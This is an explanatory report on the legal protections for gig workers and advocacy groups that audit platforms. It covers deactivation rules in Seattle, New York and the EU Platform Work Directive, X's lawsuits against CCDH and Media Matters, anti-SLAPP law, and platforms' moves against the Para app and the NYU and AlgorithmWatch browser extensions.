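A proposed class action filed on 15 June 2026 shows how workers can use the right to records. ClassAction.org summarises the complaint in *Class Action Claims DoorDash Deactivated Seattle Delivery Drivers Without Due Process*. The plaintiff, Slawson, says he began delivering for DoorDash in 2020 and had finished over 4,700 orders, with a 99 percent completion rate and a customer rating of 4.85 out of 5. DoorDash deactivated him in June 2025 for a "pattern" of accepting orders and not completing them. He says the company gave him no advance notice or evidence. He appealed the next morning, and an automated email rejected the appeal within minutes.

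He learned more only after he contacted the Office of Labor Standards. A DoorDash representative told him that, according to the company's records, he had driven at more than 300 miles per hour and had been in Germany while delivering in Seattle. His car, a Kia Niro hybrid, had a top speed of about 100 miles per hour. DoorDash eventually restored his account, but he had been locked out for over a month and says he lost thousands of dollars.

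These are one side's allegations, and the case does not involve retaliation. If accurate, they show how a right to see the company's records can expose a technical fault, and they suggest that DoorDash did not follow the procedure until the city became involved. According to the complaint, the company still deactivates hundreds of Seattle couriers every quarter.

New York City enacted a similar law in December 2025. According to The Race to the Bottom's summary, platforms may deactivate food delivery workers only for just cause or a genuine economic reason. They must usually give 14 days' notice and a written reason, and a worker who loses an internal appeal can go to independent arbitration through the city's consumer and worker protection department. "Just cause" seems stricter than Seattle's "reasonably related" standard, and arbitration should be cheaper than a lawsuit. But New York's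 law covers only food delivery, so it does not protect workers who clean homes through an app.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive makes it easier for workers to establish that they are employees rather than contractors, and it also gives contractors some rights.

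If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume an employment relationship, and the platform has to disprove it. For contracts that already existed on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date. American platform workers have no such presumption in most disputes.

The rules on algorithms go further than any in Seattle. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems they use to make decisions, the main parameters those systems use and the weight given to each. They must also list the grounds for closing an account or refusing payment. Workers are entitled to a concise version of this information by their first working day and before any change that affects their working conditions, and they can ask for a detailed version. If such a rule had applied to Shipt in 2020, the company would have had to explain the main factors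 behind V2 before introducing it. It would not necessarily have had to publish the formula, so an audit could still have helped check the explanation.

Two provisions could help auditors directly. Workers can demand the data that their work generates in these systems, including ratings, and can have the platform send it straight to a third party, which could be a union's research group. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must also pay the reasonable cost of an expert when the workers' representatives need one to examine a planned change to an automated system. The expert's work would be close to an audit, done with the platform's knowledge.

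Only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account. When an automated system has supported the decision, the platform must:

- give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect;
- provide a competent contact person who can discuss it;
- answer a request for review in writing within two weeks;
- correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights, or pay compensation if it can't.

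The directive also bars platforms from using automated monitoring to process workers' private conversations or to predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining collective action. Amazon's monitoring of its Flex drivers' closed Facebook groups could break that rule, depending on how automated the tool was and whether a court considered a group of thousands private.

### What the directive protects from retaliation

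Two of the directive's articles deal with retaliation, and both are narrower than they first appear. Article 22 requires states to protect workers and their representatives from adverse consequences of a complaint to the platform or of proceedings to enforce the directive. Article 23 requires states to prohibit dismissing workers, or doing anything equivalent, for using their rights under the directive. According to the preamble, suspending a worker's account is equivalent to dismissal.

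A worker who believes a platform has retaliated against them can demand written grounds for its decision. If the worker then establishes facts from which a court may presume retaliation, the platform has to prove that it acted for another reason. Moving the burden of proof matters because the platform holds the logs, and a platform that cannot explain its decision will lose once the presumption applies. States need not apply this rule in proceedings where the court itself investigates the facts.

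Neither article mentions publishing pay data, so how a worker obtained the data could matter. A courier who used the directive to demand their records, then passed them to a union, can argue that a later deactivation punished them for exercising a right. The argument is weaker for a courier who took screenshots, even if the published findings are identical. That courier might still rely on national law protecting union activity or free expression, but this varies by country and tends to favour employees.

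Genuinely self-employed workers get some of these protections, including the rights to information about algorithms, to their data and to a human decision. Articles 22 and 23 also apply to anyone performing platform work, whatever their contract. But the rules on health and safety and on consulting workers' representatives cover only employees. The right to an explanation and a review also excludes "business users", broadly traders who offer goods or services to consumers through an online marketplace. Wang explains that the EU's Platform to Business Regulation covers them instead. It requires platforms to disclose their main ranking parameters and handle complaints, but lets them withhold details that people could use to manipulate the system. A freelance cleaner who sets their own prices on a marketplace may well be a business user, while a courier whose app sets the price is less likely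 to be one.

Neither retaliation article protects independent researchers or non-profits unless they represent the workers. A non-profit with a legitimate interest can bring a case on a worker's behalf, but the directive does not protect the non-profit itself if the platform retaliates against it.

### Which countries met the deadline?

Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia were the only four of the 27 member states to have adopted the required laws by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, which is based on EUobserver's reporting. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only three, without Lithuania.

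The remaining countries are at different stages. Haász reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive, and that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, reports that the main provisions of the Czech draft should take effect on 1 January 2027. Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that unions warn some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws when they implement the directive, which forbids states to use it as a reason for lowering protection.

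The delay affects workers because a directive binds governments, so a courier in Berlin generally can't enforce it against a private platform until Germany passes a law. The courier can ask a court to interpret existing German law in line with the directive, or try to sue the state for its failure, but neither is much help to someone who has just lost their income. The European Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in adopting a different directive, on whistleblowers.

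Existing data protection law applies everywhere in the meantime. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. A platform that lets software close an account is therefore already taking a serious risk. The rule on automated dismissals is less of a deterrent when a manager closes the account by hand out of annoyance at an audit.

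### The same worker under four sets of rules

Suppose a grocery courier called Ana pools her receipts with 200 colleagues. On 1 March 2027, they publish a report showing that a new formula has cut their pay. On 8 March, the platform closes her account, citing "fraud". She has never knowingly broken a rule.

| Ana's position | Is publishing the pay data protected? | What must the platform give her? | Who has to prove what? |
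|---|---|---|---|
| US employee | Yes, as joint action over pay | No written reasons under the NLRA | The Board's lawyers must show that the report was a motive. The employer must then show it would have dismissed her anyway. |
| US contractor, in a place with no special law | No | Whatever her contract promises | She has no claim under the NLRA unless the Board finds that she is really an employee. |
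| Seattle courier | Yes, because statements about pay are not a valid ground | Notice with reasons and records, 14 days ahead unless the case is one of egregious misconduct | The company needs evidence of the fraud it cites. |
| EU platform worker, in Italy | Partly, depending on how she got the data and on national law | Written reasons by 8 March, and a reply to a review request within two weeks | If the facts suggest she was punished for using the directive, the platform must prove another reason. |

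As an employee, Ana has the strongest claim in theory. The interval was only a week, and her name is on the report, so the employer would struggle to deny knowing about it. Much would depend on whether the employer had treated other people with the same fraud flag the same way. If she won, she would get her job back and her lost pay, but the case could take years, and she might not see the fraud file until late in it.

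The contractor could file the same charge and argue that the platform had misclassified her. The Board would have to settle her status before considering retaliation, and the platform would have a strong reason to contest this, since losing could affect its whole workforce. She might have a claim under the contract, but platforms write those contracts, and many require private arbitration. Realistically, her main option is the platform's own appeal form.

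In Seattle, the platform could skip the 14 days' notice by alleging fraud, so Ana could lose her income just as suddenly. But she would be entitled to the records behind the accusation. If she submitted a challenge on 9 March and heard nothing, she could sue on 23 March. The city could investigate any missing records immediately, but could not examine the fraud accusation until June. This is a large improvement for a contractor, and she would not have to prove what anyone at the company was thinking.

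In Italy, assuming the national law follows the directive closely, a person would have to make the decision, and Ana would have written reasons the same day. If she had obtained her pay history through a formal request, she could argue that the platform punished her for using a right under the directive, and the week between the report and the deactivation might be enough to shift the burden of proof. If she had relied on screenshots, she would probably have to base her case on Italian labour law. If she lived in Germany, and its parliament had still not acted by March, she could not yet hold the platform to the directive.

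## What happens to advocacy groups that publish critical findings?

A non-profit that publishes an audit doesn't risk losing a courier account, as a worker might, but the laws that protect workers rarely cover it. The main threat it faces from a platform is a lawsuit. The best-documented examples come from social media, where X, formerly Twitter, sued two non-profits within four months of each other in 2023. The case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) was formally about how the group had obtained its data, while the one against Media Matters for America is about whether the group's findings were accurate.

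### How CCDH obtained its data

CCDH consists of two affiliated non-profits, one in Washington and one in London, that report on hate and misinformation online. X objected to three of their publications. *The Disinformation Dozen*, from March 2021, attributed almost two-thirds of the anti-vaccine content on social media to twelve people. An article from November 2022, a few weeks after Elon Musk bought the company, disputed his claim that hate speech on the platform had fallen. *Toxic Twitter*, from February 2023, estimated that ten accounts that Musk had reinstated would earn the company up to $19 million a year in advertising.

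For the first two, CCDH used Brandwatch, a company whose software lets paying customers search and analyse social media posts. X licensed its data to Brandwatch under a contract that prohibited sharing it with third parties. CCDH was not a customer. According to X, it borrowed the login of a customer, the European Climate Foundation, a Dutch non-profit that X also sued.

For *Toxic Twitter*, CCDH's researchers scraped 9,615 public tweets from the ten accounts using SNScrape, a tool that works through Twitter's own search function, and they described this method in the report. X alleged that the report also drew on Brandwatch data, but the judge found only one reference to Brandwatch in it, to a post on the company's blog about advertising prices.

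X sued on 31 July 2023 and eventually made four claims:

- breach of contract, because CCDH had accepted terms of service that banned scraping when it opened an account in 2019;
- violation of the CFAA, because CCDH had used someone else's login to reach the Brandwatch data;
- interference with X's contract with Brandwatch;
- inducing Brandwatch to breach that contract.

X did not claim that CCDH had taken a trade secret. It called the Brandwatch data "non-public", but Brandwatch's business was selling access to that data, and anyone could read the tweets in *Toxic Twitter*.

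X did not sue for defamation, although it accused CCDH of cherry-picking data to make false claims. It said that at least eight regular advertisers had paused their spending as soon as they saw CCDH's work, and that at least five other companies had shelved planned campaigns. It put its losses at "at least tens of millions of dollars" and used that figure for both its contract claim about scraping and its two interference claims about Brandwatch.

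### Why the judge dismissed the case

In *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*, Judge Charles Breyer dismissed all four of X's claims on 25 March 2024, before the two sides had exchanged evidence. He decided that X's factual allegations, which a judge assumes to be true at that stage, would not add up to a valid claim.

Three of the claims rested on California law, so CCDH could use the state's anti-SLAPP statute against them. The defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech on a public issue or from conduct furthering that speech. The plaintiff must then show a reasonable probability of winning.

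X argued that its complaint was about "illegal access of data", not speech. Breyer rejected this partly because gathering data for a report counts as newsgathering, which the statute covers. Whether CCDH gathered the data improperly would matter only at the second step. X's lawyers also undermined the argument at the hearing by conceding that they had not alleged any loss X would have suffered if CCDH had scraped the tweets and never told anyone.

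#### The contract claim

Under California law, a company suing for breach of contract can recover only losses that the parties could reasonably have foreseen when they made the contract. X and CCDH made theirs in 2019, before the pandemic and before Musk owned Twitter, when Twitter had policies to limit harmful posts. CCDH could not have predicted that Twitter would change hands, readmit the people it had banned and lose advertisers after CCDH wrote about them. X replied that its policies had always been subject to change. The judge called this argument an "absurd extension of the law" because it would make the consequences of any future policy foreseeable.

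The First Amendment was a separate obstacle. To win a defamation case, a company must prove that a damaging statement was false. If the company is a public figure, it must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. These requirements would mean little if a company could recover the same losses by suing for breach of contract instead. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a public figure could not avoid the actual malice rule by suing for emotional distress. In 1999, a federal appeals court applied the same principle to Food Lion, a supermarket chain that had sued a television network over an undercover investigation of its food handling. The chain could not recover its lost sales, because they resulted from what viewers learned from the broadcast.

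X said its losses were different because they were tangible and could be counted, but Food Lion could presumably have counted its lost sales too. Breyer instead distinguished losses caused by the breach itself from losses caused by other people's reactions to what the defendant published. He compared the case with one in which anti-abortion activists secretly filmed Planned Parenthood staff. Planned Parenthood recovered the cost of extra security, which it would probably have needed even if the activists had never released the videos. X's losses all came from advertisers reacting to CCDH's conclusions.

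Suppose a couriers' group scrapes a delivery company's website and overloads a server, which costs $8,000 to repair. The group then publishes a report, and advertisers withdraw $2 million. On this reasoning, the company could seek the $8,000 for breach of contract if the group could have foreseen such damage when it accepted the terms. To recover the $2 million, the company would have to sue over the report itself and prove it was false.

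The argument has some exceptions. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed a man to sue newspapers that had promised him confidentiality and then printed his name, which cost him his job. Publishing his name was itself the breach of contract. An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement and then publishes what it covers would be closer to those newspapers than to CCDH.

X asked for permission to add other losses to its claim. Its lawyers said that staff had spent dozens of hours, perhaps over a hundred, investigating what CCDH had taken, and that new defences against scraping had cost tens of thousands of dollars or more. These losses did not depend on anyone's reaction to the report, so they raised no First Amendment problem. Breyer still refused, because he did not believe that collecting 9,615 public tweets through the site's own search tool could have required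 such a response, or that CCDH should have expected one. CCDH had also published exactly what it did, which left little to investigate. He contrasted the case with X's suit against Bright Data, a company that X accused of scraping and selling millions of records and overloading X's servers.

#### The CFAA claim

The anti-SLAPP statute does not apply to federal claims, so CCDH had to defeat the CFAA claim on ordinary grounds. A company suing under the CFAA must show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. In 2021 the Supreme Court explained that the CFAA focuses on technological harm, such as corrupted files. X relied on the cost of its internal investigation and its lawyers' fees, neither of which involved harm to a computer. Nobody had altered or deleted any data, and the servers that CCDH reached belonged to Brandwatch.

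#### The interference claims

Both claims required X to show that CCDH had caused Brandwatch to break its contract. But X had said in its complaint that Brandwatch did not know about CCDH's access until recently, so CCDH could hardly have persuaded Brandwatch to break it. X argued that the access was itself the breach. The judge answered that any failure to secure the data must have come before the access, since otherwise CCDH could not have got in. The claims also sought the same advertising losses as the contract claim and failed for the same constitutional reason.

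#### What the ruling left open

Breyer wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", but he dismissed the contract and CFAA claims because X had not identified a loss that it could recover. He did not decide whether CCDH had broken the terms of service, whether a ban on scraping is enforceable against researchers, or whether borrowing a login counts as unauthorised access. The dismissal was therefore a narrower victory for scraping than it is often taken to be. A platform that could show damage to its own servers would have a better case, and so might one whose contract sets the damages for a breach in advance. X added such a clause in November 2024, which charges $15,000 for every million posts that someone accesses in a day beyond its limit. CCDH's 9,615 tweets would have been far below that limit.

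Because CCDH won under the anti-SLAPP statute, X also became liable for CCDH's legal fees, Courthouse News reported. X appealed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, and other organisations urged the Ninth Circuit to uphold the dismissal. Nayar and a co-author described the suit on the foundation's site as an attempt to stifle criticism.

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 30 September 2026, two and a half years after the dismissal. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, one judge questioned X's theory of contract damages and another doubted that the two non-profits could be liable for publishing true information. Judges' questions don't reliably predict their rulings, and no decision had been reported by early December. A ruling for CCDH based on what it could foresee in 2019 would help only groups in a similar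 position, and a platform could respond by rewriting its terms. Other auditors would benefit more from a First Amendment ruling, which would protect any group whose critics object mainly to its conclusions.

### X's case against Media Matters

Media Matters is a liberal American group that monitors conservative media. On 16 November 2023 it published screenshots of advertisements on X for Apple, IBM, Oracle and other large companies beside posts that praised Hitler and the Nazis. X's chief executive had said that the platform protected brands from appearing next to such content. IBM suspended its advertising the same day, and Apple and several other companies soon followed. Musk had endorsed an antisemitic post the day before the article appeared, so it is difficult to tell how much the article contributed to the suspensions.

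X sued four days later in a federal court in Texas. According to its complaint, Media Matters had used an account more than 30 days old, which avoided X's advertising filter for new users. The account followed only 30 others, all belonging to people who posted extreme content or to large advertisers. Media Matters then scrolled and refreshed the feed until the combinations it wanted appeared. X did not say that the screenshots were fabricated. It said the account had seen 13 to 15 times as many advertisements per hour as an average user, and that only Media Matters, out of more than 500 million users, had seen the IBM, Comcast and Oracle advertisements beside the posts in question.

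A deliberately extreme test account can show that a system is capable of placing an advertisement beside a Nazi post, but not how often that happens to ordinary users. If the article claimed only that X had placed advertisements beside such posts, the screenshots support it, and X's objection amounts to saying that readers lacked context. X has a much stronger argument if a reasonable reader would have understood the article to mean that such placements were common. Media Matters has defended the article as accurate, and it needed only a few examples to make its point about the chief executive's assurance.

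X's claims in Texas included business disparagement, which resembles defamation but protects a company's commercial interests. It requires proof of a false statement made with malice, a burden X had avoided in the CCDH case. Such a claim is harder to dismiss early because deciding whether a test was misleading usually requires evidence about how the testers set it up and what they knew, whereas a judge can decide from the complaint alone that advertisers' reactions to a report are the wrong kind of loss. In August 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the case, finding that X had alleged enough for it to continue.

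X's subsidiaries also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore, so the group had to hire lawyers in three countries to defend largely the same reporting. It eventually invoked X's terms of service, which required disputes to be heard in San Francisco. Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters’ Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (2025) reports that X had by then been pursuing its claims in several places for 15 months. At a hearing in November 2025, the appeals judges considered whether Media Matters had waited too long. The parties were still arguing about where the case belonged two years after Media Matters published its article.

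### The cost of being sued

Media Matters laid off about a dozen employees in May 2024, and its president blamed a "legal assault on multiple fronts". The New York Times reported in July 2025 that the group had run up about $15 million in legal fees in 20 months and had discussed closing. The fees covered government investigations as well as X's lawsuits. A group can run up legal fees this large without any court finding that it published something false.

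Much of the expense comes from discovery, the stage at which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. In Texas, X sought information about Media Matters' donors. O'Connor ordered the group to produce it, but an appeals court suspended his order in October 2024 because the demand was probably too broad. By then the group had paid lawyers to fight the demand in two courts. Donors who expect a lawsuit to expose their names may also stop giving for good, even if the group later wins the case.

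Lawsuits can affect researchers who have never been sued. Breyer cited a survey of 167 academics and researchers, which found that more than 100 studies of X had been diverted, delayed or cancelled. Over half of those interviewed said they feared that X would sue them over their findings or data. The survey does not show how many studies this fear disrupted. Some would have stopped anyway because X ended free access to its data in early 2023.

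Parties other than platforms also bring such cases. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (July 2026) reported that a court had dismissed a suit accusing researchers of helping to censor social media users. Techdirt, which is openly hostile to such suits, argued that this one had already silenced its targets. That is a judgement, but a researcher who has spent years as a defendant would probably find it plausible.

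### How anti-SLAPP law works

Thirty-nine American states and the District of Columbia have an anti-SLAPP law, according to *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Cobern, Handal and Bogorad, 2026), a brief for a company that wanted the Supreme Court to strengthen these laws. Under California's law, which was the first, the defendant files a "special motion to strike", and the plaintiff must respond with evidence that it will probably win. Discovery stops in the meantime. If the motion succeeds, the plaintiff pays the defendant's legal fees. If it fails, the defendant can appeal before trial.

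The statute was written for state courts, but many disputes between a platform and a non-profit end up in federal court, because they are based in different states or because the company has added a federal claim. Federal courts have their own rules on when to dismiss a case, and these often conflict with anti-SLAPP laws. *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal From Denials of California Anti-SLAPP* (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025) lists five federal appeals courts that restrict the use of such laws: the Second, Fifth, Tenth, Eleventh and D.C. Circuits. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, held in 2019 that the Texas anti-SLAPP law does not apply in federal court. Media Matters therefore could not file an anti-SLAPP motion, whereas CCDH, which X had sued in San Francisco, could.

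The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, still applies parts of the state's anti-SLAPP law, but in October 2025 it removed one of the most valuable, a defendant's automatic right to appeal immediately after losing an anti-SLAPP motion. Jenner & Block's *An Erie October Surprise* traces the case, *Gopher Media v. Melone*, to a dispute over parking spaces at a San Diego pizzeria, which led to claims and counterclaims that included defamation over posts on Instagram and Yelp. Gopher Media, a marketing agency, filed an anti-SLAPP motion, lost and appealed. Eleven judges unanimously overturned a rule that had stood since 2003, reasoning that the motion is too closely tied to the merits of the case for an appeals court to consider it separately.

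The table compares what remains in federal court with the procedure in California's own courts.

| | California state court | Federal court in California |
|---|---|---|
| What the plaintiff must show at the outset | Evidence that it will probably win | Usually only allegations that would support a claim if true |
| Discovery | Stops when the defendant files the motion | Continues unless the judge stops it |
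| Rewriting the complaint | Not allowed while the motion is pending | Usually allowed |
| Appeal if the defendant loses the motion | Immediate | Usually only after the case ends |
| Legal fees if the defendant wins the motion | The plaintiff pays | The plaintiff pays |

*Gopher Media* affects groups that lose their motions because of a judge's mistake, so it would not have changed the outcome for CCDH, which won its motion. Before October 2025, such a group could appeal before trial. Now it generally has to go through discovery and perhaps a trial first, or settle. The judge can still allow an early appeal on an important and disputed legal question, and the group can ask the appeals court to intervene, but it has no right to either.

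The law's remaining protections may not last. Turner and colleagues, who filed a brief supporting the right to appeal, consider the recovery of legal fees one of the most important parts of the law. The Ninth Circuit left fee recovery in place, but it assumed, without deciding, that the law applies in federal court. Four of the judges wrote that it should not apply there at all, while two argued that at least the rule on fees should survive.

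In January 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Berk v. Choy* that federal courts could not enforce a Delaware law requiring medical malpractice plaintiffs to file an expert's statement supporting their case. Bloomberg Law's *California Anti-SLAPP Law Takes a Hit in Supreme Court Ruling* (2026), a commentary by three practising lawyers, argues that the same reasoning threatens California's requirement that plaintiffs produce evidence early. That seems right, although the Ninth Circuit had already stopped applying the requirement when a motion challenges only the legal basis of a claim. The fee rule is less vulnerable because it determines who pays at the end and does not affect when a judge may dismiss a case. Even in New York, where the federal courts restrict anti-SLAPP laws, a judge concluded in 2025 that defendants could still use the fee provisions.

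The Supreme Court has twice declined to settle whether and how anti-SLAPP laws operate in federal court. On 15 June 2026 it refused to hear Gopher Media's appeal (*U.S. High Court Won't Review Dismissal Of Appeal In Anti-SLAPP Online Review*, Mealey's, 2026), and on 5 October it turned down *Wealthy, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Spencer Cornelia, et al* (US Supreme Court, 2026). According to SMU's *Petitions and applications docketed on May 29, 2026* (2026), the petition in the second case said that the appeals courts were divided three ways on the question. Refusing to hear a case does not endorse the lower court's ruling. For now, a non-profit's protection depends heavily on where the company sues, which the company normally chooses.

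A company can also choose claims that the anti-SLAPP law doesn't cover. If X had sued CCDH only under the CFAA, CCDH would still have won, because that claim failed independently of the anti-SLAPP law, but it would have had to pay for its own defence.

The European Union adopted an anti-SLAPP directive in April 2024 and gave member states until 7 May 2026 to implement it. It allows courts to dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, to require the claimant to put up money for costs, and to order a claimant who has abused the process to pay the defendant's legal fees and a penalty. It applies only to civil cases with a cross-border element, so it would not cover a Spanish platform suing a Spanish union in Madrid over a purely domestic matter unless Spain extended the rules to such cases. It would cover a suit in Dublin by an Irish company against an American non-profit, but the court might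 well decide that a dispute over how realistic a test account was is not manifestly unfounded and needs a full hearing.

The directive also covers lawsuits filed outside the EU. Member states must refuse to enforce a foreign judgment against someone based there if the foreign case would count as manifestly unfounded or abusive under their own law. The target can also sue in its home courts for the costs and damage that the foreign case caused. If a platform sued a Berlin non-profit in Texas, the non-profit could try to recover its American legal fees in Germany, once Germany had implemented the rule. Collecting the money might be difficult if the platform had no assets in Europe.

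### Pressure from governments

Governments have also acted against some of these groups, using different methods from those of platforms. The groups' defences differ too, because an official who punishes a critic can violate the First Amendment, which does not bind platforms. The critic can sue to stop the official.

On the day X sued Media Matters in 2023, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation into whether the group had committed fraud by manipulating data on X. He demanded internal documents under the state's consumer protection law. Media Matters sued him in Washington, D.C., and in May 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped him from enforcing the demand. The judges concluded that he had probably been retaliating against the group for its reporting.

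That same month, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal competition and consumer protection law, sent Media Matters a demand of its own. The agency said it was investigating whether advertisers and advocacy groups had illegally coordinated boycotts of media companies. An agreement among competing advertisers to withhold business can break competition law, so this was a legitimate subject to investigate. But the FTC demanded much more than evidence of such an agreement, including the documents Media Matters had exchanged in its litigation with X. In August 2025 a federal judge in Washington blocked the demand. She found that the FTC had probably been motivated by retaliation, citing hostile remarks about Media Matters by people the agency's chairman had hired. The FTC appealed.

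These rulings helped Media Matters avoid handing over its files, but it had to bring two lawsuits to obtain the rulings while still defending itself against X.

The State Department has used immigration law against non-profit staff. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would refuse visas to foreigners it considered responsible for censoring Americans. His examples were foreign officials who threatened to arrest people in the United States over posts on American platforms, or who demanded that those platforms adopt particular moderation policies. In December 2025 the department applied the policy to five Europeans. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had overseen the EU's rules for online platforms. The other four, including Imran Ahmed, the chief executive of CCDH, worked for non-profits.

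Rubio said that the five had led organised efforts to coerce American platforms into suppressing opinions they opposed. Another official cited *The Disinformation Dozen* to explain the decision about Ahmed, and accused him of working with the Biden administration to turn the government against American citizens. CCDH did call on platforms to remove the twelve people named in the report, including Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who later became health secretary. The government's argument is strongest against officials like Breton, who could threaten a platform with fines. CCDH could only publish its findings and urge companies to act on them, which are ordinary forms of advocacy.

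The policy threatens researchers it has never named. Many people who study American platforms are foreign citizens working at American universities, and a finding that a platform should remove more content could put their right to stay at risk. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an association of people who study technology companies, challenged the policy, and a federal court suspended it in July 2026 (*Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*).

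Ahmed's own case went less well. He is a British citizen who lives in the United States as a permanent resident with his American wife and their child, so he faced deportation and not just the loss of a visa. He sued the government in December 2025, and on Christmas Day a judge in New York temporarily barred officials from detaining or removing him. A court dismissed his suit in September 2026.

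## Can a platform block an audit tool or the collection of data?

A platform can often stop an audit tool without going to court. The tool usually needs data, accounts or a place in an app store, and the platform either controls these itself or can complain to the company that does. American law limits what a platform can sue over, but it rarely prevents a platform from changing its own software.

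### DoorDash and Para

Para was an app for delivery drivers. When a DoorDash job came with a large tip, DoorDash's app showed only part of it, so a job that appeared to pay $8.50 might turn out to pay $15. But the data DoorDash sent to the driver's phone included the full amount. EntreCourier's *Will Para Tip Transparency Make More Money or Get You Deactivated?* explains that Para extracted this figure and displayed it before the driver decided whether to take the job. Data & Society's *Deliver Us from Tip Theft* (2021), citing Motherboard, reports that Para had been downloaded 250,000 times by 24 July 2021.

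By then the feature had stopped working. DoorDash rewrote its code in July to cut Para off, according to Vice's *No Dasher, No Deliveries*. Phones no longer received the full amount, so Para could not extract it. A blog for drivers, *Doordash Para App Transparent Dasher Driver* (2021), reported that DoorDash also sent Para a cease-and-desist letter in early August. The blog is the only known source for the letter.

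In a statement quoted in KSUT's *Why DoorDash Drivers Are on Strike* (2021), DoorDash said that Para was scraping its platform "without authorization". It also raised concerns about privacy and data security. DoorDash had a commercial reason for hiding large tips as well. According to KQED's *Why Some DoorDash Drivers Are on Strike*, the company said that many drivers would otherwise keep declining orders with smaller tips.

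The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) answered that it was hard to see how telling drivers their pay could be a privacy problem. That is true of the tip, but Para's way of obtaining it created a risk. A reader of EntreCourier pointed out that the tip feature asked drivers to type their DoorDash email address and password into Para's own form. The blog's author, who is friendly with Para's founders, accepted the correction after checking with the company. A start-up that collects thousands of drivers' passwords is an attractive target for thieves, whatever its intentions. But DoorDash responded by removing the tip from the data, which did not protect the passwords.

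### Facebook and two browser extensions

The Ad Observatory was a New York University (NYU) project on political advertising. Facebook's public library of political ads did not show how advertisers had chosen their audiences, so the researchers built Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed to volunteers and Facebook's explanation of why each person was seeing them. More than 6,500 people had joined within about a month of the launch, according to Fox Business' *Facebook seeks shutdown of NYU research into political ad targeting* (2020).

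Facebook had warned the researchers before the launch that the extension would breach its terms of service. In October 2020 the company gave them 45 days to stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts. Clark (2021) gave the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*. He wrote that the researchers had programmed the extension to evade detection, and that it collected usernames and links to profiles, including those of people who had never installed it. He also cited an FTC privacy order against Facebook, and said the researchers had turned down an offer of more complete data on the 2020 election.

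Samuel Levine, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not require the shutdown and allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension twice before recommending it to users. Mozilla's *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* reports that the extension did not collect personal posts or information about friends. These findings are partly consistent with Facebook's account, because an ad carries the name of whoever placed it, so any tool that copies ads will collect some names of people who never agreed to take part. But an advertiser who pays to show a political message to strangers has a weak claim to keep that name private.

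Facebook's choice of penalty is also hard to reconcile with its explanation. The Markup noted that the company closed the researchers' personal accounts but left the extension running. Volunteers' data could still reach NYU. According to a statement by the researchers' leader, Laura Edelson, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, NYU, Knight Institute Condemn Facebook’s Effort to Squelch Independent Research*, the team lost access to Facebook's ad library and to CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking posts. They had used both to find faults in the library.

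A month earlier, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, had ended a similar study of Instagram, which Facebook owns. About 1,500 volunteers had installed a browser add-on that copied their Instagram feeds. The group compared what people posted with what their followers saw, and concluded that the algorithm probably favoured pictures of bare skin and that politicians reached more people when their posts contained no text. Facebook denied both findings.

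In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the add-on broke Facebook's ban on automated data collection, and that the company would have to move to "more formal engagement" if they did not resolve the matter. It also argued that the study breached the GDPR, because volunteers' feeds contained pictures of people who had not consented. AlgorithmWatch replied that volunteers were sharing only what Instagram had shown them, and that its server deleted other people's data on arrival. Deleting the data may not be enough legally, because receiving personal data counts as processing it even if it is deleted immediately. But the GDPR does not always require consent, and research in the public interest can have another legal basis.

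No court considered the dispute. AlgorithmWatch ended the project on 13 July, saying it could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars. Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook* reports that Facebook denied threatening to sue and said it had wanted the research to continue within its terms. Both accounts could be sincere, since a phrase such as "more formal engagement" can sound routine to a company with a large legal department but alarming to a small non-profit.

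### When is collecting data a computer crime?

American platforms have often relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986 to deal with hacking. It forbids intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or going beyond the access one has been given. Violations can be crimes, and courts interpret the law's access rules the same way in criminal and civil cases. If breaking a website's terms were enough to make access unauthorized, a researcher who opened a fake account could in theory go to prison.

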